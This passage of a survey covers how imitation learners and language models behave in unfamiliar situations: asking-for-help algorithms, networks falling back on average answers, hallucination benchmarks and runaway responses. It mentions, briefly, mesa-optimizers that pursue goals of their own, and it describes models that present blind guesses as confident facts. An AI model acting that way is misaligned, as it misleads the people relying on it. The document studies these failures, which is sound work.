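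They also bound the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator, the direction that, unlike behaviour cloning's, heavily penalises acts the demonstrator would never commit.

The minimum also protects against a bad model that has predicted the demonstrator well so far. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the result, presents the method as a way to limit "mesa-optimizers", learned models that pursue goals of their own. Such a model can lower the probability of an action and so trigger a request to the demonstrator, but it can't raise that probability above what the correct model assigns unless the imitator has dropped the correct model.

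### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation of a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the employee answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and food that photographs well. For each client and question, she says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve unknown probabilities and 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her.

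A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's true preferences do. A client who always wants a restaurant with a star quits after one recommendation without a star.

In 20 runs with different random seeds and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the demonstrator an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation at only about 12,300 of those steps, so the imitator asked at about 4% of them.

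The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps in the run described in detail. For one combination of answers, the most plausible model gave a probability of 0.22, but another model in the top set gave 0.11, so the imitator used the lower value.

If all the models start with equal weight, α/w is about five in a billion, so the imitator was very unlikely to drop the correct model. But the limit on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰, far too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The small number of requests is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't predict.

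The simulation shows that the method can work when the designers know every form the demonstrator's behaviour could take. It doesn't test unfamiliar situations, because the same three clients keep coming back and their tastes never change.

### Choosing the models and the threshold

All the guarantees require the correct model of the demonstrator to be on the imitator's list. If every model on the list predicts that the demonstrator would drive through a dead traffic light as if it were green, the imitator will drive through without asking. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think a close approximation might be good enough, but they don't prove it.

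The list could include every program that runs within a certain time limit, with less prior weight for longer programs. Such a list also contains programs that copy the demonstrator perfectly until today and then do something else, so at any moment some program predicts something different from the rest. Whether that program has enough weight to trigger a request depends on α, so α largely determines what counts as unfamiliar.

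Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the correct model, though the designers don't know that weight. The imitator may drop the correct model if α is too large, and may keep asking the demonstrator for a very long time if α is too small, since the limit on asking grows with 1/α³.

The designers can help by having the demonstrator choose every action at first. If half the models make a wrong prediction at each step, the correct model's weight roughly doubles each time. But if one model departs from the demonstrator at step 1, another at step 2, and so on, each answer rules out only one model and the imitator learns almost nothing.

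Computing the weights is another obstacle. A time limit on the programs makes the calculation possible in principle, but going through every program would take far too long. A real system would have to approximate the weights, perhaps with an ensemble of networks. The networks might all make the same mistake, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Asking when no earlier case is close enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian calculations and rely on similarity between situations. They assume "local generalization", which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, and m(s) the demonstrator's action there. The assumption is that, for some number L,

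|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

If L is 0.5 and two situations are 0.02 apart, using the advice for one in the other changes the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.01.

This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose every situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 30,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in another. The wrong action has an average chance of catastrophe of one in 120,000 if L is 1. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It makes about 480,000 wrong choices, and the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is about 98%, even though the demonstrator is perfectly safe.

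Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They therefore assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. This assumption limits how far the right answers in different sections can vary independently. The class can be infinite, but the agent must be given one that contains the demonstrator's policy.

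In their algorithm, an ordinary learning program proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar stored situation in which the demonstrator took that action. If that situation is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the demonstrator what to do, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then to keep improving the learning program.

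The agent searches only cases with the same action, so it can also detect a strange action in an ordinary scene. If the program proposes swerving into the oncoming lane at a green light, and the demonstrator has never done so, the agent finds no matching stored case and asks.

The learning program limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one to about L × ε. The agent uses a smaller ε for longer runs, which makes it more careful from the start. As the planned run length T grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the demonstrator and the share of steps at which it asks the demonstrator both go to zero.

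Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in worlds where mistakes can be permanent. If n numbers describe each situation, their limit on the share of steps with a request shrinks roughly as

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Halving this share takes a run 16 times longer when n = 1 and about 4 million times longer when n = 10, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations could help a lot, since their agent begins with none.

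The distance has to reflect what matters for the decision. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the distance between them would have to be large. The distance between a dead traffic light and a working one would also have to be large. The agent only needs to find the distance to the nearest stored case, but it must do this perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

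The two approaches therefore face much the same problem at a dead traffic light. Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks only if one of its leading models treats a dark lamp differently from a lit one, and Plaut and colleagues' agent asks only if its distance measure does. In both cases, the knowledge that the lamp matters has to come from the designers or from earlier data.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

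In both theories, the demonstrator answers immediately and nothing in the environment changes before the answer arrives. The stronger theorems of Cohen and colleagues also require that other people respond to an action in the same way whether or not the imitator asked for help. A car that waits at a junction for an answer breaks this condition, because other drivers react to the delay.

Waymo's robotaxis asked for confirmation during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, and their requests piled up. Waymo's driving system is not a pure imitator, and the requests were an extra check on its built-in four-way-stop rule. Waymo says it introduced them out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

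The backlog had consequences beyond traffic jams. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Slow answers may not explain all of these cases, but the cases show that stopping the car is not always a safe default.

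This kind of backlog can happen even when the average rate of asking is low. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. About eight people can handle the requests if they arrive evenly. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the fleet needs 100 people. The same situations tend to be unfamiliar to all cars that run the same software, so their requests arrive at the same time.

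The person who answers also has to know what to do. *When and What to Teach* (2026) presents a method for programs that carry out tasks on websites. Before asking for a demonstration, the method uses past results to estimate whether the teacher could solve the current problem.

Because the cars run identical software, one answer can also serve the whole fleet. Waymo can now tell its cars about a regional outage so that they no longer need to contact remote staff at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This prevents the backlog by removing the check, so the cars rely more on the four-way-stop rule. That rule would have been wrong at some junctions during the December outage, where police officers were directing traffic by hand.

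## Neural networks fall back on an average answer (2023 onward)

Most imitators are single neural networks, with no distance check or list of rival models to trigger a request for help. What they do in an unfamiliar situation depends on how the network extends what it learned. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards one fixed answer, which is roughly the best guess it could make without seeing the input.

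The finding contradicted the common belief that networks are erratic and overconfident far from their training data. That belief had good mathematical grounds.

### Confidence that grows with distance

Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a different linear formula in each. The outermost regions extend forever, so an input that keeps moving away from the data in a straight line eventually stays in one region. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in almost every direction the network's confidence in one class then approaches 100%.

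Suppose that in some outer region, the score for "go" increases by 0.1 relative to the score for "stop" with each unit of distance. If the two scores start out equal, the probability of "go" is 0.73 after 10 units, 0.993 after 50 and 0.99995 after 100. This confidence comes only from extending a straight line, and no recording supports it.

The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues also show that one older design, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, avoids the problem by giving every class nearly equal probability far from the data.

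Networks that predict quantities have a similar problem. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on various curves and found that the networks' predictions became almost perfectly straight lines just outside the training range. The networks could continue a straight line correctly if the training data covered enough directions, but they could not continue a quadratic or a cosine.

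This could matter on the road, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose a driver needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, and the recordings go up to 30 metres per second. At that speed the driver needs 90 metres, and the distance is rising by 6 metres for each extra metre per second. A network that continues this slope would allow 150 metres at a speed of 40, but the driver would need 160. At 60 it would allow 90 metres too few.

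Newer kinds of unit don't necessarily help networks handle inputs outside their training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with GELU units, which are standard in language models, to square numbers between −3 and 3. Given 200, it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

### The best guess without looking

Kang and colleagues call the fixed answer the optimal constant solution. If y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L is the training loss, it is

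the constant f that minimises (1/N) × [L(f, y₁) + L(f, y₂) + … + L(f, y_N)]

Because f is a constant, it can't depend on the input. Its value depends on the loss:

| Training loss | What the network predicts | Optimal constant solution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (log loss for classes) | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training data |
| Squared error | A number | The average of the training answers |
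| Gaussian log loss | A mean and a spread | The mean and spread of all the training answers |

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, using each of the three losses on some of the datasets. They then tested the networks on altered or unfamiliar data, such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photos, and skin images from patients in another country.

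The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell each test set apart from the training data, as a measure of how unfamiliar the test set was. Their novelty score is the average probability this classifier gave to the right answer on the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them with certainty. They also measured how far the network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution, using KL divergence for two of the losses and squared distance for the third.

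The predictions moved closer to the constant as the novelty score rose, and the trend was fairly consistent across losses, network types and kinds of change. In the networks that predicted a spread, the spread grew, as it does in the optimal constant solution. This growth is evidence against the possibility that a network's outputs simply shrink towards zero on strange inputs, which would also make its class probabilities more even.

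Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar Amazon reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less sure of the answers they get wrong, so this selection would itself push the predictions towards the average. The novelty score can also be misleading, because a test set of only night scenes would score high even if the training data contained plenty of night scenes and the network handled them well.

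### How the input loses its influence

Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and then adds a bias, a set of learned numbers that are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues explain the fallback as follows:

1. During training, the weights come to respond mainly to a small number of directions, the ones in which the signals from training inputs lie.
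2. An unfamiliar input produces a signal that lies partly outside those directions, so multiplying it by the weights gives a smaller result.
3. The loss builds up from layer to layer, and the signal gets weaker as it approaches the output.
4. The biases keep their full size and therefore largely determine the output.
5. Training has set the biases so that, on their own, they give something close to the optimal constant solution.

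A driving example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a network's recordings are 90% "continue" and 10% "brake", and its bias favours continuing by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A familiar obstacle sends a signal of 6 in favour of braking. If the obstacle looks less familiar, less of that signal survives:

| Share of the signal left | Probability of braking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
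| 25% | 0.33 |
| 0% | 0.10 |

Kang and colleagues checked these steps in networks trained on handwritten digits, small photos and ImageNet. In the later layers, the signal shrank as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photos. They also calculated what the digit and small-photo networks would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result closely matched the optimal constant solution.

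The theory behind the mechanism covers only deep ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes and are trained by infinitely small steps. It shows that the output will be small if the signal at any layer falls outside a single narrow direction. It doesn't prove that the signal from unfamiliar inputs does fall outside that direction, though the experiments support this hypothesis.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that the bias matches the overall average. In a version of the network with a single bias, at the output, the bias provably depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. It matches the overall average only if those borderline examples contain the same mix of classes as the rest. In driving data, half of the borderline moments might be "brake" even though braking is rare overall. The bias would then favour neither action, and the fallback would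 be closer to 50% than to the 90% in the table.

### Strange inputs that make the signal stronger

An unfamiliar input can also strengthen the network's internal signals. Kang and colleagues slightly altered handwritten digits to mislead the network as much as possible. These adversarial inputs had a higher novelty score than ordinary test digits, but the network's predictions moved away from the average and its internal signals grew.

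The same thing happened by accident with a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. Blurring the photos moved its estimates towards the average, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An imitator could make a similar mistake with anything that resembles a strong cue, such as a green shop sign behind a dead traffic light.

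This helps reconcile the fallback with the older theorems, which concern inputs that are unfamiliar because they have been scaled up. Multiplying every number in the input by a thousand makes the internal signals larger, whereas an odd photo of normal brightness often makes them smaller. Rocha and colleagues therefore expect runaway predictions mainly from networks with few inputs, unlimited outputs and no normalisation (a step that rescales the internal signals).

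Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They proved that in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such layer keeps the expected output within a finite limit for every input, while without it some training sets lead to unlimited outputs. In a test on proteins larger than any in the training data, networks with a normalisation layer explained 50% of the variation in the quantity they predicted, compared with 31% for networks without one. Both were almost equally accurate on familiar proteins.

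However, an output can be limited without being average, as when a steering command stays at full lock. The fallback also doesn't seem to depend on normalisation, because Kang and colleagues saw the same internal pattern in networks without it.

### Tests in other and larger networks

Later measurements in small image classifiers support the idea that unfamiliar inputs produce a weaker signal. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that when a network trained on photos of animals and vehicles was given pictures of house numbers, its internal representations of them clustered near zero.

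In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) measured how much weaker such representations are. In a network of moderate size, representations of new images similar to the training images were on average 0.84 times the size of those for the training images, and representations of very different images were 0.76 times the size. The very different images also lined up less well with any known class, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.96 for training images. If both effects reduce the signal in proportion, about 56% of it remains. In the braking example, the probability of braking would then be 0.76, so the network would have moved only part of the way to its fallback.

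Longer training can make the effect stronger. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, studied networks that learn several groups of classes one after another. They used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. They proved that, late in training, the average representation of an unfamiliar class shrinks by a constant factor per step:

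1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, for example, it halves about every 14,000 steps. The theorem assumes that this average already lies outside the directions the network uses to separate the classes it is learning. It also covers only the average. The spread around that average may not vanish, so a single unfamiliar image can still produce a strong signal.

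The pattern is much less reliable in large pre-trained networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 models trained on ImageNet and concluded that unfamiliar images do not generally have smaller representations. Plain black or single-colour images often did, but natural photos of unfamiliar things could have larger representations than images from the training classes. They point out that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Abrahao adds that in vision transformers, a layer normalisation just before the classifier removes differences in size.

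This undermines one step of the mechanism but doesn't show what the large networks predict, because Müller and Hein measured the size of the representations, not how far the predictions were from the average. A large representation still has little effect on the output if it is nearly orthogonal to the final weights.

AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, so record-breaking events test them on conditions they have never seen. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, reports that these models mostly beat a leading physics-based model overall but did worse than it on record-breaking events. The researchers who ran that comparison blamed a limited ability to extrapolate. This could be another case of falling back on an average answer.

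However, a muted prediction is not enough to show that a network has fallen back on the optimal constant solution. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low if the test includes only events that turned out to be extreme. Suppose the day's conditions justify a forecast of 35 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, and the record is 38. The record will be broken about 16% of the time, and a forecast of 35 will be too low every time it is. That forecast still depends on the day's conditions, so it isn't the optimal constant solution. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that AI models that predict a range of outcomes gave accurate probabilities for extreme heat and missed far fewer records than the physics-based forecasts did.

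Kang and colleagues left imitation learning for future work. Fine-tuned language models have since shown a similar pattern, and some robot policies fall back on a single stored motion.

### When the average answer is the wrong one

Falling back on an average is cautious only if the average answer is. Kang and colleagues showed this with a task in which a program could name the class of a picture or abstain. It scored +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores on average

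0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The researchers trained one network to predict the score of each option, and the program chose the option with the highest prediction. When a picture was so strange that the predictions approached their averages, the predicted score was about −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the program abstained. An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures almost never abstained, because "abstain" was never the correct label.

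In tests on four datasets, the two programs scored about the same on familiar pictures, but the one that predicted scores outscored the other by more as the pictures became stranger. Kang and colleagues say that other methods of deciding when to abstain are probably better still. With these scores, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above 80%. An ordinary classifier's probabilities could also support a cautious rule based on that threshold, but someone would have to add the rule.

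The caution comes from the scores and the balance of the classes. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.1, a blind guess would be worth +0.01 and the same network would fall back on guessing. It would also guess if one class made up 90% of the data, because always naming that class would be worth 0.9 − 0.4, or +0.5.

The driving example has that imbalance. It is only an illustration, but if the signal disappeared completely, the imitator would give "continue" a probability of 0.9 whatever was in the road. A program that always took the most probable action would never brake. Predicting scores on the same scale wouldn't fix this, because continuing would score +0.5 on average and pulling over, if it counted as abstaining, would score 0. Pulling over would become the fallback only if the penalty for wrongly continuing were greater than 9. The recordings don't contain such penalties,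 since they show only what the driver did.

A designer could instead give each braking example nine times the weight in training, which would make the fallback an even split. But this would also make the imitator brake more often in familiar scenes. At an amber light where the demonstrator brakes half the time, it would brake 90% of the time.

A steering model trained with squared error falls back on the average steering angle in its recordings. If the recordings contain equal numbers of left and right bends, that average is close to straight ahead, so the car won't turn enough to follow an unfamiliar bend.

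An imitator that falls back on an average answer repeats a manoeuvre the demonstrator often made, but in a situation where the demonstrator would not have made it, which makes the imitator permissive there. Rocha and colleagues think a plausible constant answer can be more dangerous than an absurd one, because people are less likely to suspect it.

An ensemble could also fail to detect this fallback. The optimal constant solution depends only on the training answers and the loss, so networks trained on the same recordings would all fall back on nearly the same one. Their disagreement could therefore shrink as a scene became stranger, and an imitator that requests help only when its models disagree might keep driving.

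## Language models guess or abstain on unfamiliar prompts (2024 onward)

When a language model is asked about something it doesn't know, its answer tends to resemble the training answers to other questions beyond its knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* by changing only those training answers, which changed the model's guesses. Katie Kang also led the 2023 study of networks that fall back on the optimal constant solution. A language model's fallback depends on a smaller set of examples than the fallback in those networks, and developers can find and rewrite these examples.

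### Whose behaviour a language model copies

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The demonstrators are the people who wrote that text, though very few of them meant it as a demonstration. During supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers, and the demonstrators are the people or the other model that wrote those answers.

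Both stages are behaviour cloning, with tokens as the actions and the preceding text as the situation. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. This stage has no demonstrator, so a deployed chatbot is not a pure imitator. It may have habits that no writer had, because those habits earned reward.

Even before any fine-tuning, models handle strange text in a fairly orderly way. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, gave small language models beginnings such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate" and looked at which words they predicted next. The last word suggests one set of continuations and the rest of the sentence suggests another. The models' predictions were close to a blend of the two:

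log p(word) = λ₁ × log p(word, given the rest) + λ₂ × log p(word, given the last word) − a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. As with the averaged log scores in Filos and colleagues' driving planner, one very low score can almost rule a word out, so a word must fit both cues to get a high probability. The pattern held in English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages, though the balance between the cues varied. The models continued generating text in every case.

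Web text gives a model few examples of people admitting they don't know something. People rarely publish a page to say they don't know where a minor painter was born, and those who write about the painter mostly know the answer. The text therefore shows confident statements of fact, and a model that has never seen the painter's birthplace imitates the confident tone without knowing the answer.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

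Fine-tuning can make this worse. Suppose a writer looks up the painter's birthplace and writes a correct answer for the fine-tuning set. If the pretrained model has no information about the painter, it can't work out the town from the question. It can still lower its loss by learning to answer such questions with the name of a plausible town.

Kang and colleagues call this a blind guess. It is again the optimal constant solution, but calculated only over the fine-tuning examples unfamiliar to the pretrained model, because the model can do better than a constant on the familiar ones.

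The experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short answers. To score how unfamiliar a question was, the researchers showed the pretrained model a few solved examples followed by the question. For MMLU, the score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct option. For TriviaQA, it was the number of wrong answers among 12 sampled from the model.

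In the first MMLU experiment, the correct answers in the training examples were spread evenly over the four letters, for both familiar and unfamiliar questions. On new questions, the fine-tuned model favoured the right letter when the question was familiar, but its predictions moved towards 25% for each letter as questions became less familiar. The researchers then changed the unfamiliar training examples so that half had B as the answer and half had C. The model trained on the changed data still did well on familiar questions, but its predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C on unfamiliar ones.

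For TriviaQA, they trained three models on different labels:

| Fine-tuning labels | Behaviour on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" labels, placed at random | "I don't know" no more often than on familiar questions |

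The random labels are the important control. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model can correctly answer 700 of 1,000 training questions. Labelling the other 300 "I don't know" links that response to questions the model can't answer. Assigning the 300 labels at random would instead put about 210 on questions it can answer and 90 on questions it can't. The label would then appear on about 30% of each group, so training wouldn't teach the model to use it more for one group than the other.

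This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get honest answers by training a model to copy honest people. A careful writer says "I don't know" based on her own knowledge, not the model's. Unless the gaps in her knowledge happen to match the model's, her admissions of ignorance will act much like the random labels, and her correct answers to hard questions will train the model to present guesses as facts. To fix this, developers have to test which questions the pretrained model can answer and then write answers to match, departing from what the demonstrator would have said.

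The experiments cover only one kind of novelty, in which the test questions looked like the fine-tuning questions but differed in how much the pretrained model had learned about their subjects. Kang and colleagues distinguish this from prompts unlike anything in fine-tuning, to which models tend to respond with nonsense instead of plausible errors.

### How the reward sets the point at which a model abstains

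Kang and colleagues ran a similar test with reinforcement learning. The model could answer or abstain, and its reward was +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining was −3 in one version and 0 in the other.

If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When abstaining earns −3, answering is better for any probability of being correct, p, above zero. When abstaining earns 0, answering is better only if p is above 0.6. A blind guess on a four-option question has p = 0.25 and earns −1.75 on average, which is more than −3 but less than 0. Consistent with this, as questions became less familiar, the model trained with −3 for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, and the one trained with 0 increasingly abstained.

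More generally, a model that maximises its average score should answer when

p > (score for abstaining − score for a wrong answer) / (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer)

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly abstention | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Free abstention | +2 | −3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary accuracy test | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

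The last row describes most exams for language models. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) explains Kalai and colleagues' 2025 argument that such exams encourage models to make things up, because guessing is the best policy when abstaining earns nothing. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions, one that leaves the other 40 blank scores 60, while one that guesses scores about 70. The second model ranks higher despite giving about 30 false answers. A developer who picks training methods by such scores will tend to pick methods that produce guessing.

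When nobody can check every answer, developers train a reward model, a network that predicts how good an answer is, and use its predictions as the reward. But the reward model also receives unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for false ones, with an even mix of the two among the familiar examples. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the predictions for unfamiliar answers rose towards 1, even for false answers. When those examples were all false, the predictions fell towards 0.

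Reward predictions that are too high do more damage than ones that are too low, because they reward the language model for inventing things that the reward model can't check. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem when it overestimates the value of untried actions. Kang and colleagues also used a form of pessimism, training reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar material. Language models trained by reinforcement learning with these reward models wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard ones.

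### How often the models of 2026 guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained. In late October 2026, the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort in November.

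The rate is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% and the other with a rate of 4%. Out of 100 questions, the model with the higher rate gives about 30 wrong answers and abstains 20 times, so 37% of the answers it gives are false. The model with the lower rate gives 2 wrong answers and abstains 48 times, and 4% of its answers are false. (Some of those 48 may be questions it would have got right if it had tried.)

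Knowing more doesn't make a model guess less. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the firm's overall ranking to fewer hallucinations. The two models came out within two months of each other, and a gap of 4% to 59% is hard to explain by differences in their pretraining data. A difference in how the companies treated unknown answers in training would fit Kang and colleagues' account, but the scores can't show whether there was one.

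### Guesses that sound like knowledge

A guess does less harm if the reader can recognise it. Sadi and colleagues queried five open-weight models in May 2026 to test whether a model's wording shows when it is guessing. They wrote 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out what the question was about. For example, a question about the tribe of which Geronimo was a chief became a question about the tribe of "this chief", to which the sensible response is usually to ask which chief.

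The models asked for clarification, or declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. The outcomes for all questions were:

| | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked or declined | about 2% | 33.7% |

The models responded with a question far more often when information was missing, but they gave wrong answers almost as often as when it was complete. Among the answers they did give, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Difficulty doesn't explain the rise, because each question was tested in both a complete and an incomplete version. In 97 cases a model got the complete version right and the incomplete one wrong, and the reverse happened in only 20.

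The models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would miss 75.3% of the errors, and 36% of the answers they checked would be right. The wording predicted whether an answer was wrong with an AUC of 56%, little better than guessing. When the models answered an incomplete question, they stated their assumptions or noted that something was missing only 5.7% of the time.

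These figures probably overstate the problem for the best models. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer accurately and concisely, which discourages caveats, and ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting. A few of the questions were also flawed because they referred to answer options that the models couldn't see. Still, all five models, which came from several developers, had clarification rates between 31.7% and 35.9%.

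The model's internal signals may be more informative than its wording. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answer to an unusual question was right. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, and an unusual version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method works like this:

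1. On ordinary questions, find the part of the network's internal state that carries the result the answer depends on, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the network on an unusual question and copy out that part.
3. Insert it into the network's runs on ordinary questions that it answered correctly.
4. If those runs now produce the same answer as the unusual question did, predict that the answer is right.

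The test checks whether the model is using its usual method, on the premise that a correct answer should come from that method. Across five tasks, the test improved the average AUC on unusual questions by about 14% over earlier approaches, including using the model's own confidence. However, researchers first have to work out how the model solves the task, so the test suits a familiar task in an odd form better than a task nobody foresaw.

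### Unreadable prompts

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) gave models short strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no readable request. They counted how often the response reached 20,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book.

Such responses are too rare in some models to measure by trying prompts at random, so the researchers worked in stages. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses. By making small changes to these, they built a new set of 1,000 whose responses were all at least that long, and then repeated the process. Each stage narrows the set to the top tenth. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, 33.5% of the prompts in the set reached 20,000 tokens after three stages, so the estimated probability for a random prompt is

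0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

| Model | Share of random prompts with a 20,000-token response |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03% |

Most of these models usually stopped early. GPT-OSS-20B's typical response was about 330 tokens long. Claude's low figure is partly due to the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts before the model could respond. The rates also depend heavily on how the nonsense is generated. Using a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to a hundred. The estimates don't measure how often this happens to real users.

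In the long responses that Eshra and colleagues selected as examples, the models often identified a sensible way to end the response but kept writing. Nemotron Nano wrote that it should ask for clarification, then considered in the next sentence what the string might mean and continued for another 19,498 tokens. Qwen3.5 drafted a polite request to send the text again, labelled it final, and then rewrote it repeatedly. A DeepSeek model wrote that it was confused and needed to stop, but continued for about 18,000 tokens until it reached the limit. With GPT-5.4, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance in nearly every such case, so the user would have seen no answer.

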